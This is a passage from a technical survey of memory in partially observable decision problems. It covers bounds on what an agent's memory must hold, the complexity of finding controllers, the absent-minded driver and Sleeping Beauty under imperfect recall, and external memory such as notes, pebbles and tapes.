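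- In each version, every policy that is close enough to optimal reaches a certain shared state, at a time $t$ in one version and $t'$ in the other, with probability at least $\rho$.
- No action is good in that state in both versions, and in each version the good actions beat all others by at least $g$.

If the agent's expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in every version, the distributions of its memory in that state differ by at least

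$$1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\gamma^{t}g} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\gamma^{t'}g}$$

in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The reason is that equal memories lead to equal action probabilities, which can't be right in both versions.

The bound can be exact, as in the corridor example. We treat the two signs as two versions and assume the agent always reaches the junction. If it turns correctly 90% of the time in each version, its shortfall is $0.1\gamma^t$, so the distance must be at least 0.8. A bit that is right 90% of the time gives exactly this minimum, since $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$.

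Discounting weakens the requirement. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a junction 500 steps away, the prize is worth less than 0.007 at the start, so an agent that forgets the sign can still be within 0.01 of optimal.

Yamin and colleagues tested trained agents in a corridor with no sign. The agent can see whether its goal is the upper or lower arm of the junction, but the up and down controls may be swapped, and it can find out only by trying one. Without memory, no policy can succeed more than 50% of the time. Over eight training runs, the memoryless agents averaged 19%, because they often wavered at the junction until time ran out. Agents with a window of three steps averaged 88%, and two kinds of agent with a recurrent network, which updates its own summary of the history, averaged 75% and 78%. An agent that was told whether its controls were swapped always succeeded.

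When the agents first reached the junction, nobody could tell from their internal states whether the controls were swapped. On later visits, a simple classifier could tell with at least 97% accuracy for the agents with memory, but did no better than chance for the memoryless ones.

These results illustrate the theorem but don't quite test it, because no agent in this maze can meet the theorem's condition of being near-optimal in both versions. On first arrival the agent has no evidence about the controls, so in at least one version it risks a wrong step that an agent knowing the controls would avoid.

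A second theorem by Yamin and colleagues shows when the environment's dynamics can be recovered from an agent's memory. It uses probe goals such as "be in the upper cell after the next step". The value of pressing a button under this goal is the probability that the button leads there. If memory is enough to predict the values of many such goals to within $\varepsilon_{\text{val}}$, it must approximately contain those probabilities. A decoder can then recover the local dynamics with an error of at most $2(\varepsilon_{\text{val}} + \varepsilon_{\text{span}})$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{span}}$ allows for gaps in what the probe goals can test. In the maze, a trained decoder cut errors in predicting the next position at the junction from 46% to 17% for one recurrent agent and from 48% to 28% for the other. It gave no improvement for the memoryless agent.

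The theorem makes the strong assumption that memory can predict these values. An agent may remember that left is better than right without remembering by how much. Nayebi proves a related limit for an agent that always takes the better side of even-money bets. Its choices don't reveal its probabilities, since it bets the same way at 0.6 and at 0.9. If it also faces bets at other odds, the probabilities can be recovered approximately. With ten evenly spaced odds and no regret, the average squared error in recovering them is at most 0.0025, so a typical error is at most about 0.05. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) gives a similar result for agents that pursue a suitable set of goals almost optimally.

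### Which histories can share a memory state

An agent can act well without storing its whole belief state by merging histories that call for the same choice. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) makes this precise using rate-distortion theory, the study of how much is lost by compressing data to a given size. In its model, the agent sees a question and must answer it using one of $K$ memory states. For a given question, histories can share a state at a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ exactly when some single action is within $\varepsilon$ of the best for each of them, however similar or different the histories look.

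Checking histories in pairs doesn't show whether they can all share a state. Suppose actions $a$ and $b$ are good after the first history, $b$ and $c$ after the second, and $a$ and $c$ after the third. Any two of these histories can share a state because they have a good action in common, but all three can't because no action is good after all of them. Choosing the best $K$ states means picking $K$ actions so that at least one of them is good after every history. This is a form of the set cover problem, and the paper proves that deciding whether a given loss is achievable is NP-complete, even when the agent knows how good every action is after every history.

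The paper's tests use language models that answer questions about long conversations. Similarity between descriptions only weakly predicted which pieces of evidence could share a memory (correlation 0.10). With the same budget, a method that stored memories by description recovered 66% of the relevant evidence, while one that separated histories when their answers conflicted recovered 83%.

This theory covers independent decisions, so it can't be applied one step at a time to an agent that acts repeatedly. Halfway down the corridor, the agent should keep walking whichever of the two signs it saw. An agent that merged the two histories there would lose half its expected reward at the junction. To merge histories safely, an agent has to consider every later decision they might affect.

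In *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, Nixon (2026) instead merges two histories only if no controller of a given size could produce different observations after them. This can separate histories whose differences don't matter for the current goal, but the resulting groups also work for other goals that depend only on what the agent sees and does.

### Memory as information about the future

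These theorems refine an older view, in which memory is useful as far as it carries what the past reveals about the future and the present observation doesn't show. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how many bits one thing reveals about another. If $Z$ is the agent's memory and $O$ the current observation, then

$$I(\text{past}; \text{future} \mid O) = I(Z; \text{future} \mid O) + I(\text{past}; \text{future} \mid O, Z)$$

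The left side is everything the past could add to the observation. The first term on the right is the part the agent has kept, and the second is the part it has lost. If the left side is zero, remembering the past can't help the agent predict what any plan would lead to. This is the case in chess when the player can see the board and knows whatever else the rules require.

In the corridor example, the left-hand side equals one bit because the sign determines which turn will be rewarded. A stored bit that is always right keeps all of that information. A stored bit that is right 90% of the time keeps only about 0.53 bits, although it lets the agent succeed 90% of the time.

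Information about the future can also be useless. Suppose the entrance has a row of twenty tiles, each black or white at random, and the agent will see an identical row after the junction whichever way it turns. The tiles carry twenty bits about the future, but none of them helps the agent decide where to turn. If the agent has one bit of memory, storing the colour of a tile would preserve as much information about the future as storing the sign, but would not increase its reward. The bound by Kutay and colleagues avoids this problem by counting only information about which action to take.

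### The difficulty of finding the best controller

Even if an agent needs only a few bits of memory, working out how to use them can be very hard. A deterministic controller without a clock assigns an action and a next memory value to every combination of memory value and observation. With two actions, two observations and two bits of memory, there are $8^8$ such controllers, or about 17 million. With three bits there are $16^{16}$, or about $2 \times 10^{19}$.

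*My Brain is Full* (2013) explains that a controller with $k$ memory states is the same as a memoryless policy in a larger environment, whose state includes the contents of the memory. Finding the best memoryless policy is already NP-hard, so a small memory doesn't make the problem easy. Finding the best policy with unlimited memory is thought to be even harder. It is PSPACE-hard even with a fixed deadline, meaning at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

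*On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (2011) shows that, for discounted rewards, optimizing a controller that chooses at random is NP-hard and at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number. Nobody knows whether that comparison is in NP. Sometimes there is no best controller because every controller can be improved on, as with Hellman and Cover's rule for telling two coins apart. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) shows that it is NP-complete to decide whether policies with a small memory can reach a goal with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

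Without a deadline, discounting or a limit on memory, planning can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) cites a 1999 proof by Omid Madani and colleagues that covers even agents that observe nothing, whose plans are just lists of actions. No algorithm can always decide whether some list, of any length, reaches the goal with more than a given probability. Trying longer and longer lists cannot show that none will work, because an even longer one might.

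Discounting lets a planner find approximate answers. If rewards are at most 1 per step, all rewards after the first $H$ steps are worth at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$ in total. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this bound is less than 0.01 after 66 steps, so the planner can ignore later rewards and search a finite, though enormous, set of plans.

*POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (Chatterjee and Chmelík, 2014) studies agents that care about their long-run average reward, with rewards between 0 and 1. If the agent must achieve an average of 1 with certainty, an algorithm can decide whether some finite amount of memory is enough, though it takes exponential time in the worst case. The problem is undecidable if the agent may use infinite memory. If the agent needs only to reach some lower average, such as 0.8, with certainty, the problem is undecidable even for finite memory.

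The last result also rules out a general computable formula for how much memory an agent needs. Suppose such a formula gave, for every environment and target average, a number of memory states that is enough whenever any finite number is. An algorithm could then check whether some controller of that size meets the target, and so decide an undecidable problem.

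## Choosing when earlier choices are forgotten

A finite-state controller with no memory and no clock must behave the same way whenever it makes the same observation, even if it has already acted on that observation. This is an extreme case of imperfect recall, in which an agent forgets things it once knew or did. Such an agent can compare policies in the usual way before it starts. But if it reconsiders partway through, it may not know which of its choices it has already made, and a different policy can then seem better.

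### The absent-minded driver

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a driver who sits in a bar planning his way home. The first exit on the highway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both exits, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same to him, and at an exit he can't remember whether he has already passed one. He has no notebook or other device to keep count.

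A plan to exit always earns 0, and a plan to continue always earns 1. The driver can do better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability $p$ at each exit, independently, his expected payoff is

$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

This is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it is 4/3. (One reliable bit of memory would get him home every time, for a payoff of 4.)

Randomizing helps because the driver can face the same decision twice on one trip, which Piccione and Rubinstein call absentmindedness. Isbell showed in 1957 that without absentmindedness, some deterministic plan is always at least as good as any random one. The expected payoff is then linear in the probabilities of the actions at any one decision, so the agent loses nothing by always taking the best action there.

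### Two calculations at an exit

Suppose the driver adopts the plan of continuing with probability 2/3 and then reaches an exit. He knew that this would happen, and he still wants the same things. Over many trips he would reach the first exit every time and the second two-thirds of the time, so the probability that he is now at the first is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + 2/3} = \frac35$$

He might now look for the best probability $p$ to use from here on, at this exit and at any later one. His expected payoff is

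$$\alpha(4p - 3p^2) + (1-\alpha)(4 - 3p)$$

which is highest at $p = (7\alpha - 3)/(6\alpha)$, or 1/3 when $\alpha$ is 3/5. Switching to 1/3 seems to be worth 1.8, while keeping to the plan is worth 1.6. Yet a driver who used 1/3 at both exits would average only 1, compared with 4/3 for the original plan.

The driver has changed $p$ while holding $\alpha$ at 3/5, but $\alpha$ is 3/5 only if he continues with probability 2/3 at the first exit. If he reasons the same way at every exit, he reaches the second one with probability below 2/3. Applying this reasoning leaves $p$ unchanged only when $p$ is 4/9, and the expected payoff is then about 1.19.

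A driver who can't randomize has the same problem. If he plans to continue, then when he reaches an exit he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one, so leaving the highway seems worth 2, while continuing is worth 1. But if he plans to leave, he must be at the first exit, where he should continue.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. They argue that the driver controls only what he does at the exit where he is now, so he should take his choice at the other exit as given. If he continues there with probability 2/3, his options now are worth

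$$\text{exit:}\quad \tfrac35 \times 0 + \tfrac25 \times 4 = \tfrac85$$

$$\text{continue:}\quad \tfrac35\left(\tfrac23 \times 1 + \tfrac13 \times 4\right) + \tfrac25 \times 1 = \tfrac85$$

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. No other probability makes him indifferent. If he continued more often at the other exit, he would do better to leave at this one, and if he continued less often there, he would do better to continue here.

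Piccione and Rubinstein had included this calculation in their original paper, and they also think the driver should follow the plan he made at the bar. But they don't think the reply is the only correct analysis. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), their response to critics, they ask why the driver should treat a change of mind as a single event when he would face the same circumstances at the next exit.

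They also describe a case in which a change of mind does last. A program calculates the driver's probability of continuing. At each exit, he can accept its output or replace the program for the rest of the trip with one that uses a different fixed probability. Suppose the program gives 2/3 and the replacement gives 1/3. If he believes he accepted the program at any earlier exit, replacing it now looks better, with an expected payoff of 1.8 rather than 1.6.

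Always replacing the program would reduce the driver's average payoff to 1, but replacing it at random a quarter of the time would raise the average from 1.333 to 1.375, so the calculation at the exit does point to a real gain. The gain exists because the replacement stays in place, which makes him more likely to leave at the second exit than at the first, much as a faint memory of having passed an exit would. In the original problem, he has no way to store such information.

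In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Gilboa suggests modelling the problem so that no agent can face the same decision twice on one path. The driver becomes two agents with the same goal, each equally likely to act first. If both must behave alike, the only equilibrium is the plan of continuing with probability 2/3. Without that requirement, there is another equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Its average payoff is 2, which the driver himself could never achieve. Piccione and Rubinstein count this against the model.

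### Probabilities about where one is

The figure of 3/5 is a self-locating probability, the probability that the driver is at one exit and not the other. Such probabilities can behave oddly even when there is nothing to decide. In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Aumann and colleagues consider a passenger in a car that leaves the road with probability 1/2 at each of two intersections. Suppose the passenger finds himself at an intersection and can't tell which. Weighted by expected visits, the probability that he is at the first is 2/3. The probability that the car leaves at the first intersection has therefore fallen from 1/2 before the trip to $\tfrac23 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac13$, although he has learned nothing unexpected.

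The Sleeping Beauty problem has the same structure. Researchers toss a coin and wake Beauty once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of each awakening. "Thirders" hold that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/3, because if the experiment is repeated many times, only a third of awakenings follow heads. "Halfers" hold that she should keep it at 1/2.

Which probabilities an agent should use for decisions depends on how it thinks its choices are connected. Under causal decision theory, the driver assumes that his present choice doesn't affect what he does at the other exit. Under evidential decision theory, he treats it as a sign that he makes the same choice at both. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, build on earlier work that pairs each theory with its own way of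 assigning probabilities. A causal agent should count visits, as thirders do. An evidential agent should count whole trips, so that each possible trip that reaches an exit keeps its original weight relative to other such trips.

Applying all four combinations to the driver gives these results:

| Probabilities | Decision theory | Stable $p$ | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count visits | Causal | 0.667 | 1.333 |
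| Count trips | Evidential | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| Count visits | Evidential | 0.528 | 1.275 |
| Count trips | Causal | 0.743 | 1.316 |

An evidential driver who counts trips maximizes $4p - 3p^2$, as he did at the bar. If he counts visits, he maximizes $2(4p - 3p^2)/(1+p)$ instead. Counting visits gives double weight to trips that pass the first exit, which makes him leave too early because his decision rule already accounts for his behaviour at both exits.

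A causal driver who counts trips must also divide each trip's probability between the exits on it. Piccione and Rubinstein consider dividing it equally. If the driver plans to continue with probability 2/3, he then thinks he is at the first exit with probability 2/3 instead of 3/5. Continuing seems worth 5/3 and leaving only 4/3, so he continues too often.

Calculus shows why causal reasoning goes with counting visits. Write $c$ and $e$ for the probabilities of continuing and exiting, so that the expected payoff is $U = 4ce + c^2$. At the best plan,

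$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial c} = 4e + 2c = \frac83, \qquad \frac{\partial U}{\partial e} = 4c = \frac83$$

The driver makes 5/3 visits per trip on average, and $\tfrac53 \times \tfrac85 = \tfrac83$. Tewolde and colleagues explain that, in general, the value a causal agent gives an action, multiplied by the expected number of visits, equals the derivative of the overall payoff with respect to that action's probability. A causal agent that counts visits therefore has no reason to change its policy exactly when no small change would give a first-order improvement.

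Bets lead to the same pairings. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a bet that, in Beauty's case, would be offered at every awakening and would win her 1.10 if the coin landed heads and lose her 1 if it landed tails. A causal halfer values each bet at $0.5 \times 1.10 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0.05$ and accepts. But she loses twice after tails, so accepting every time yields $0.55 - 1 = -0.45$ on average. An evidential halfer refuses because she counts both losses. A causal thirder also refuses. If the prize were 2.50, accepting every time would gain 0.25 on average, but an evidential thirder would value the bet at $\tfrac13 \times 2.50 - \tfrac23 \times 2 = -0.5$ and refuse.

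*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) generalizes part of this. When the payoffs from separate decisions add up, a causal thirder always maximizes the total expected payoff, while a causal halfer sometimes doesn't. In problems where they don't add up, such as the driver's problem, a bad result doesn't show that the agent's probabilities were wrong, because an agent with acceptable probabilities can still do badly by failing to coordinate with its past and future selves.

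These arguments would settle what Beauty should believe only if everyone agreed on a decision theory. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) notes that whether betting arguments succeed seems to depend on which theory Beauty accepts. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, argues that the driver's paradox arises only for thirders. The result for each pairing also depends on how one formulates the two theories. *Lost memories and useless coins*, for example, finds a different solution for each of the four pairings.

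### Stable plans that are not the best

For the driver, the only plan that passes the causal test is also the best one. In other problems, a worse plan can pass too. For the agent with the red and green buttons in the section on keeping to a plan, always pressing red also passes, although always pressing green would earn more.

Tewolde and colleagues show that the best plan always passes the evidential test (with trips counted), and that any plan passing this test also passes the causal one (with visits counted). Neither statement holds in reverse. In one of their examples, an agent can choose left, centre or right at two points it can't tell apart. To get 5, it must go left, then right, then choose X at a later point. If it goes right immediately, it gets 1 for choosing Y at the later point and nothing for X.

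An agent that always chooses centre gets nothing, but it passes the causal test because changing one choice can't earn it the 5. An evidential agent sees that choosing left or right at random at both points, and then X, would average 5/4. But always going right and then taking Y also passes the evidential test, though it earns only 1. The test covers changes to only one kind of decision at a time, and reaching 5/4 from there requires changing two together.

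### How hard it is to find a plan

The driver's expected payoff is a polynomial in his probability of continuing. In any problem with imperfect recall, the expected payoff is a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's choices, and one can turn any polynomial into such a problem. Finding the best plan is therefore as hard as maximizing polynomials over sets of probabilities.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that deciding whether some plan achieves a given payoff is NP-hard. This holds even if the agent can't tell any of its decision points apart and the problem is at most three moves long. It also holds for some problems without absentmindedness. By contrast, an agent that forgets nothing can find its best plan in time polynomial in the size of the tree of possible histories. (That tree can be exponentially larger than the compact description of a POMDP, so this is compatible with the hardness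 results in the previous section.)

Even approximating the best plan's value is hard. With payoffs between 0 and 1, it is NP-complete to tell whether some plan reaches a given value or every plan falls short of it by at least some fixed amount below 1/8. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states this result and also considers plans that pass the causal test, which gradient methods can find to modest precision in polynomial time. Finding such plans with exponentially small error is complete for the class CLS, under a mild condition on how rarely the agent can reach a decision. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for that class.

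Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, obtain similar results for the evidential test. If the number of actions at each decision is fixed, the problem can again be solved to modest precision in polynomial time. At high precision, it is complete for PLS, a class of local search problems that includes CLS.

They also study forgetful agents that have opponents. In their example, a footballer chooses a side of the goal before the whistle and again just before kicking, having forgotten her first choice, and she can shoot properly only if the two choices match. If she favours one side, the goalkeeper learns to cover it. If she picks a side at random with equal probability each time, her choices often differ, and she would do better to always pick the same side. So no pair of strategies is stable. For games with several players, even deciding whether an equilibrium exists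 is harder than NP under standard assumptions.

The 2026 paper tests practical methods on 61 single-agent problems. A commercial solver that guarantees the best plan finished only on tiny ones. Regret matching algorithms performed best. They keep a running total of how much better each action would have done than the current mixture of actions, then choose actions in proportion to the positive totals. They were usually faster than gradient descent, often by orders of magnitude, and found plans at least as good. These plans pass the causal test but may still fall short of the best plan.

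Some kinds of forgetting are easier to handle, such as A-loss recall, in which the agent loses information only because it forgets its own actions. Polynomial-time methods exist for such problems, and *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2025) extends them to a larger class by changing the order of actions. This extension doesn't cover absentmindedness. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) doesn't either, because it assumes that players always know how many actions have taken place, and the driver could use that number to tell the exits apart.

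*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) studies how much an agent would gain from a perfect memory. With perfect memory, the driver's payoff would triple, from 4/3 to 4. There is no general limit on the gain, but one can bound it using the number of times the agent may face the same decision and the role of chance. Suppose a highway has ten identical exits, with a payoff of 1 for taking the last and 0 otherwise. The best plan for a driver who can't keep track of the exits is to continue with probability 0.9 at each one, which gives an expected payoff of $0.9^9 \times 0.1 \approx 0.039$. A driver who could count them would get 1.

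An agent can be designed to forget. Tewolde and colleagues mention an AI driving assistant that must judge how good a driver is without being allowed to store information about them. They also treat many copies of one program as a single forgetful agent. For example, if a recommendation system runs on thousands of phones that can't communicate for a day, a deterministic policy would show every user the same content, and the system would learn little. The copies do better by choosing at random, as the driver does in the absentminded driver problem.

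## Notes, trails and other memory outside the agent

The absent-minded driver could get home every time by using his car radio. At each exit he would leave the highway if the radio was on, and otherwise turn it on and continue. He would still forget the first exit, but he would know from the radio that he had passed it. The radio would then be external memory, which is anything outside the agent's internal state that gives it information about the past. A notebook, a trail of footprints or the agent's own position can also serve as external memory.

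### A finite machine with something to write on

A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and nothing to write on. No finite automaton can decide, for every row of brackets, whether each opening bracket has a matching closing one. Suppose an automaton has ten states and is given 11 separate inputs, consisting of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 11 opening brackets. Because there are more inputs than states, two of them, say $i$ and $j$ brackets, must leave it in the same state. If $i$ closing brackets follow each, the first row balances and the second doesn't, but the automaton gives the same answer to both.

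Adding states to a finite-state machine lets it match more deeply nested brackets, but it still fails beyond some depth. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains that a finite-state model can distinguish only finitely many contexts, while nesting can be arbitrarily deep. The standard remedy is a stack, a pile of symbols that the machine can add to or remove from only at the top. The machine adds each opening bracket to the stack and removes it when the matching closing bracket arrives.

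A Turing machine has a more flexible kind of external memory. It has a finite control, as an automaton does, and a tape of unlimited length on which it can read and write one cell at a time. In each cycle it applies a fixed rule

$$f(q, \sigma) = (\sigma', m, q')$$

where $q$ is the control's state and $\sigma$ the symbol in the current cell. The machine writes $\sigma'$, moves one cell left or right according to $m$, and goes into state $q'$.

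To check a row that mixes round and square brackets, the machine moves right to the first closing bracket and crosses it out. It then moves left to the nearest bracket that it hasn't crossed out. If that is an opening bracket of the same kind, the machine crosses it out too and repeats the process. Otherwise, it rejects the row. When no closing brackets remain, it makes a last pass to check that no opening brackets remain either. Four working states are enough, however long the row is: one for searching right, one for searching left for each kind of bracket, and one for the last pass. But walking back and forth can take a number of steps proportional to the square of the row's length.

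Any real notebook is finite, so an agent and its notebook together still form a finite automaton. But a notebook with 1,000 cells, each holding one of two symbols, has $2^{1000}$ possible contents, and the agent can use all of them without having that many states itself.

### What has to stay inside

The machine needs two separate states for searching left because its state must record which kind of bracket it just crossed out. It can't get this information from the tape, because once it moves it reads a different cell. Similarly, an agent that reads a note in one room and acts on it in the next must remember the note's content on the way.

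*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) shows how little a language model needs to store internally when it has external memory. On its own, a deterministic language model that reads inputs of bounded length is equivalent to a finite automaton. Schuurmans connected one such model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an external table of named values and had it simulate a small Turing machine that can itself simulate any other. That machine has 15 states and two symbols, so there are only 30 combinations of state and symbol to check.

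Each of the 15 states became a written instruction in the table. In every cycle, a simple program fetches the current instruction, inserts the symbol from the current tape cell, and gives the result to the model. The model replies with the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next instruction, and the program stores all three, so even the current state and tape position are kept outside the model. Nobody had to change the model's weights.

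An agent can move everything that must last from one cycle to the next into external memory, but it can't use that memory without some capacity to read and respond. The model needs a fixed way of turning an instruction into a reply, and it has to hold one instruction while it works out the reply. The program also needs a location to look in first.

### Pebbles in a maze

An agent can store information in the places where it leaves objects, much as a Turing machine stores it on a tape. This can help an agent that has to visit every junction of an unknown network in which all the junctions look alike. *Tight bounds for undirected graph exploration with pebbles and multiple agents* (Disser, Hackfeld and Klimm, 2018) reviews the known results for mazes on a square grid. No agent with finite memory can explore all of these mazes, even with one pebble to drop and pick up again, but an agent with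 finite memory and two pebbles can.

An agent without pebbles needs on the order of $\log n$ bits of memory to explore general networks with $n$ junctions. Disser and colleagues prove that an agent with a constant amount of memory can explore them with on the order of $\log \log n$ distinguishable pebbles, but not with fewer. Ignoring constant factors, a network of a billion junctions requires 30 bits or five pebbles.

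A pebble can store more than one bit because it can lie in many places. Its position among 1,000 junctions, for example, stores about 10 bits. The agent first uses its small memory to follow a fixed route through part of the network, then places pebbles along the route to store more information than its own memory could hold. This larger memory lets it follow a longer route, along which an equal number of additional pebbles can store even more. Each round multiplies the memory by a constant factor, so the agent needs about $\log\log n$ rounds to reach the required $\log n$ bits.

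The agent has to walk to the pebbles each time it reads or changes this memory, but Disser and colleagues show that the total number of moves is still polynomial in $n$.

### Writing as an action

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *The Act of Remembering*, put external memory into the standard model of a partly hidden environment. In their memory-augmented environment, the agent sees the memory's contents $m_t$ along with each observation $o_t$. It then chooses a pair of actions, $a_t$ for the world and $w_t$ for the memory. The memory changes according to

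$$m_{t+1} \sim \Gamma(\,\cdot \mid m_t, w_t, o_t, a_t, r_t, o_{t+1})$$

where $\Gamma$ gives the probability of each possible new content. The agent itself can be memoryless, because what it sees now includes its notes.

A finite-state controller is equivalent to a memoryless policy in a larger environment like this one, so the limits on the controller's memory apply here too. The notes are also always in view in the model, so its agent never has to search for them, unlike the agent with the pebbles.

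One example is a small grid with a cookie, a button and an invisible force that pulls the agent down. While the force is on, an attempt to move up instead moves the agent down 90% of the time. Pressing the button turns the force off. The agent can't see whether the force is on, so it needs one bit to record this. With that bit, the best policy is to press the button and then go to the cookie.

Two standard learning methods failed to learn this reliably. One problem is that the agent can write anything, including false entries. If it records "force off" before pressing the button, it seems to have moved to a much better situation, so it starts to overvalue making the false entry. The other problem is the number of choices. With four moves and $k$ bits to set, the agent has $4 \times 2^k$ combined actions, which is 8 for one bit and 4,096 for ten.

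A second example shows how a misleading record can make a learner abandon the best policy. An agent gets a reward of 1 for taking actions 1, 2 and 3 in that order, and its memory holds only the last action it chose to save. With a discount factor of 0.9, starting with action 1 is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$. If the agent instead starts with action 2 and saves it, its memory is the same as when it is one step from success. A method that estimates value from the next situation alone therefore gives this start a value of 0.9, although its true value is 0. In the experiment, such a learner kept switching between the best policy and one that earned nothing.

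Toro Icarte and colleagues got better results by restricting what the agent could write to memory. The memory has $k$ slots, and the agent decides only whether to save its current observation, which pushes out the oldest one. It can therefore record only observations it has made, and it has two writing options however large $k$ is. On the Hallway navigation tasks, agents with six slots succeeded, while agents with an LSTM, a common kind of recurrent network, did no better than chance. On two other memory tasks, about half the LSTM runs ended with poor policies, while agents with three slots succeeded consistently. The tasks were small, and the training methods were those of 2020. The researchers also prove that learning can settle on a poor policy even when the memory is large enough for the best one.

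### Notes about computations

An agent's notes can record what it has worked out as well as what it has seen. In the bet on a remote digit of $\pi$, option A pays the digit and option B pays 0.6. Suppose the agent finds an old note giving the digit, and notes of this kind are right 90% of the time, whichever value the digit has. An agent that considered 1 and 0 equally likely should now give the noted value a probability of 0.9. If the note gives 1, it takes A, which is worth 0.9. If the note gives 0, it takes the sure 0.6. Before reading the note, it can therefore expect

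$$\tfrac12 \times 0.9 + \tfrac12 \times 0.6 = 0.75$$

compared with 0.6 without the note and 0.8 if it knew the digit for certain.

Reading the note is therefore worth up to 0.15. The agent can still check after reading it. If the note gives 1, it has a 10% chance of being wrong, and discovering the error would let the agent gain 0.6 by switching to B, so checking is worth 0.06. If the note gives 0, discovering an error would gain only 0.4, so checking is worth 0.04. A note that was right only 60% of the time would be worth nothing here, because A would be no better than B even if the note gave 1.

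A second note helps only if its errors are independent of the first note's, so a copy of the first adds nothing. Two independent notes that both give 1 raise the probability of 1 to about 0.988, but before the agent reads either, having two notes instead of one adds only about 0.009 to its expected payoff.

Some results take much less work to check than to find. Finding the factors of 8051 by trying primes in order takes 23 divisions, but an agent that reads "$8051 = 83 \times 97$" in a note can confirm it with one multiplication, without knowing anything about who wrote it. A note that contains only a digit of $\pi$ can't be checked this way, so the agent has to trust it or do the computation again.

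Writing down intermediate results can also save repeated work. Suppose an agent wants to know how many routes lead from the top-left cell of a 13 by 13 grid to the bottom-right cell, moving only right or down. The number of routes to a cell is the sum of the numbers for the cells above it and to its left. An agent that applies this rule backwards from the last cell without keeping any results recalculates the same cells repeatedly and adds together 2,704,156 ones. If it writes each number in its cell, it needs only 144 additions.

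Whether to write down a result depends on how often the agent will need it. If computing it again costs $c$, reading it costs $r$, writing it costs $w$ and the agent expects to need it $k$ more times, a reliable note pays for itself when

$$w < k(c - r)$$

With $c = 10$, $r = 1$ and $w = 5$, the agent should write down a result it is sure to need once more, but not one it has only a 50% chance of needing once more.

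### When an observation reveals the past

Some features of the world serve as memory although nobody designed them to. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) defines an artifact as an observation $o$ that guarantees the agent made a different observation $o'$ earlier. In the paper's example, Alice folds the corner of a page when she stops reading. Seeing the folded page later guarantees that she saw it unfolded earlier. The definition requires certainty, so a note that is right 90% of the time isn't an artifact.

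Their Artifact Reduction Theorem concerns a history $H$ that contains an artifact. It states that some history $H'$ with one observation fewer reveals just as much about the next observation:

$$I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H')$$

The proof deletes $o'$. Since $o$ already guarantees that $o'$ occurred, deleting $o'$ loses nothing.

However, the proof assumes that $o'$ occurred a fixed number of steps before $o$, while the definition requires only that it occurred at some earlier time. Suppose someone presses a button at step 1 or step 2, with equal probability, and nothing happens at the other step. At step 3 a lamp is on in either case, and at step 4 a bell rings only if the press came at step 1. The lamp is an artifact of the press, and the full history determines whether the bell will ring. If the agent deletes the press and closes the gap, both histories become "nothing, lamp", and the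 agent loses the one bit it needs to predict the bell. Leaving a gap where the press was would preserve that bit, but the agent would then have to store the gap's position. The proof would cover a lamp that also showed how long ago the press was.

The theorem is also about the number of observations, not the number of bits. If $o$ determines $o'$, a well-compressed record of $H$ takes no more space than one of $H'$, because it doesn't have to store $o'$ separately.

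An artifact can save an agent from having to remember something until it is needed. In the corridor from the section on how much history an agent must keep, a sign at the entrance shows which way to turn at the far end, and an agent without memory succeeds half the time. Suppose the corridor is wide enough to walk along either wall. The agent can then walk along the wall on the side the sign points to. If it stays by whichever wall it sees beside it and turns towards that wall at the junction, it succeeds every time without internal memory. The wall carries information about the sign only because of how the agent walks, so whether something is an artifact can depend on the policy as well as on the surroundings.

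### A visible path: memory or guidance?

Martin and colleagues tested their idea on a 13 by 13 grid, in which an agent learns to walk from a fixed start to a hidden goal. Each cell has its own faint pattern of black and white pixels. The agent gets a reward of 1 each time it reaches the goal, then starts again. In some versions the researchers drew a path on the floor, and in another the agent left a trail that gradually faded. They tested two kinds of learner. The simpler one scored each action by a weighted sum of the pixels it saw, and the table gives its average total reward over 30 runs.

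| Weights per action | No path | Shortest path | Random path | Landmarks | Own fading trail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 184 | 6,467 | 146 | 193 | 250 |
| 64 | 1,921 | 6,969 | 3,900 | 2,368 | 2,029 |
| 256 | 6,842 | 9,697 | 8,292 | 7,657 | 7,599 |
| 400 | 6,434 | 9,272 | 8,102 | 7,475 | 7,639 |
| 576 | 7,784 | 9,514 | 9,005 | 8,509 | 8,085 |

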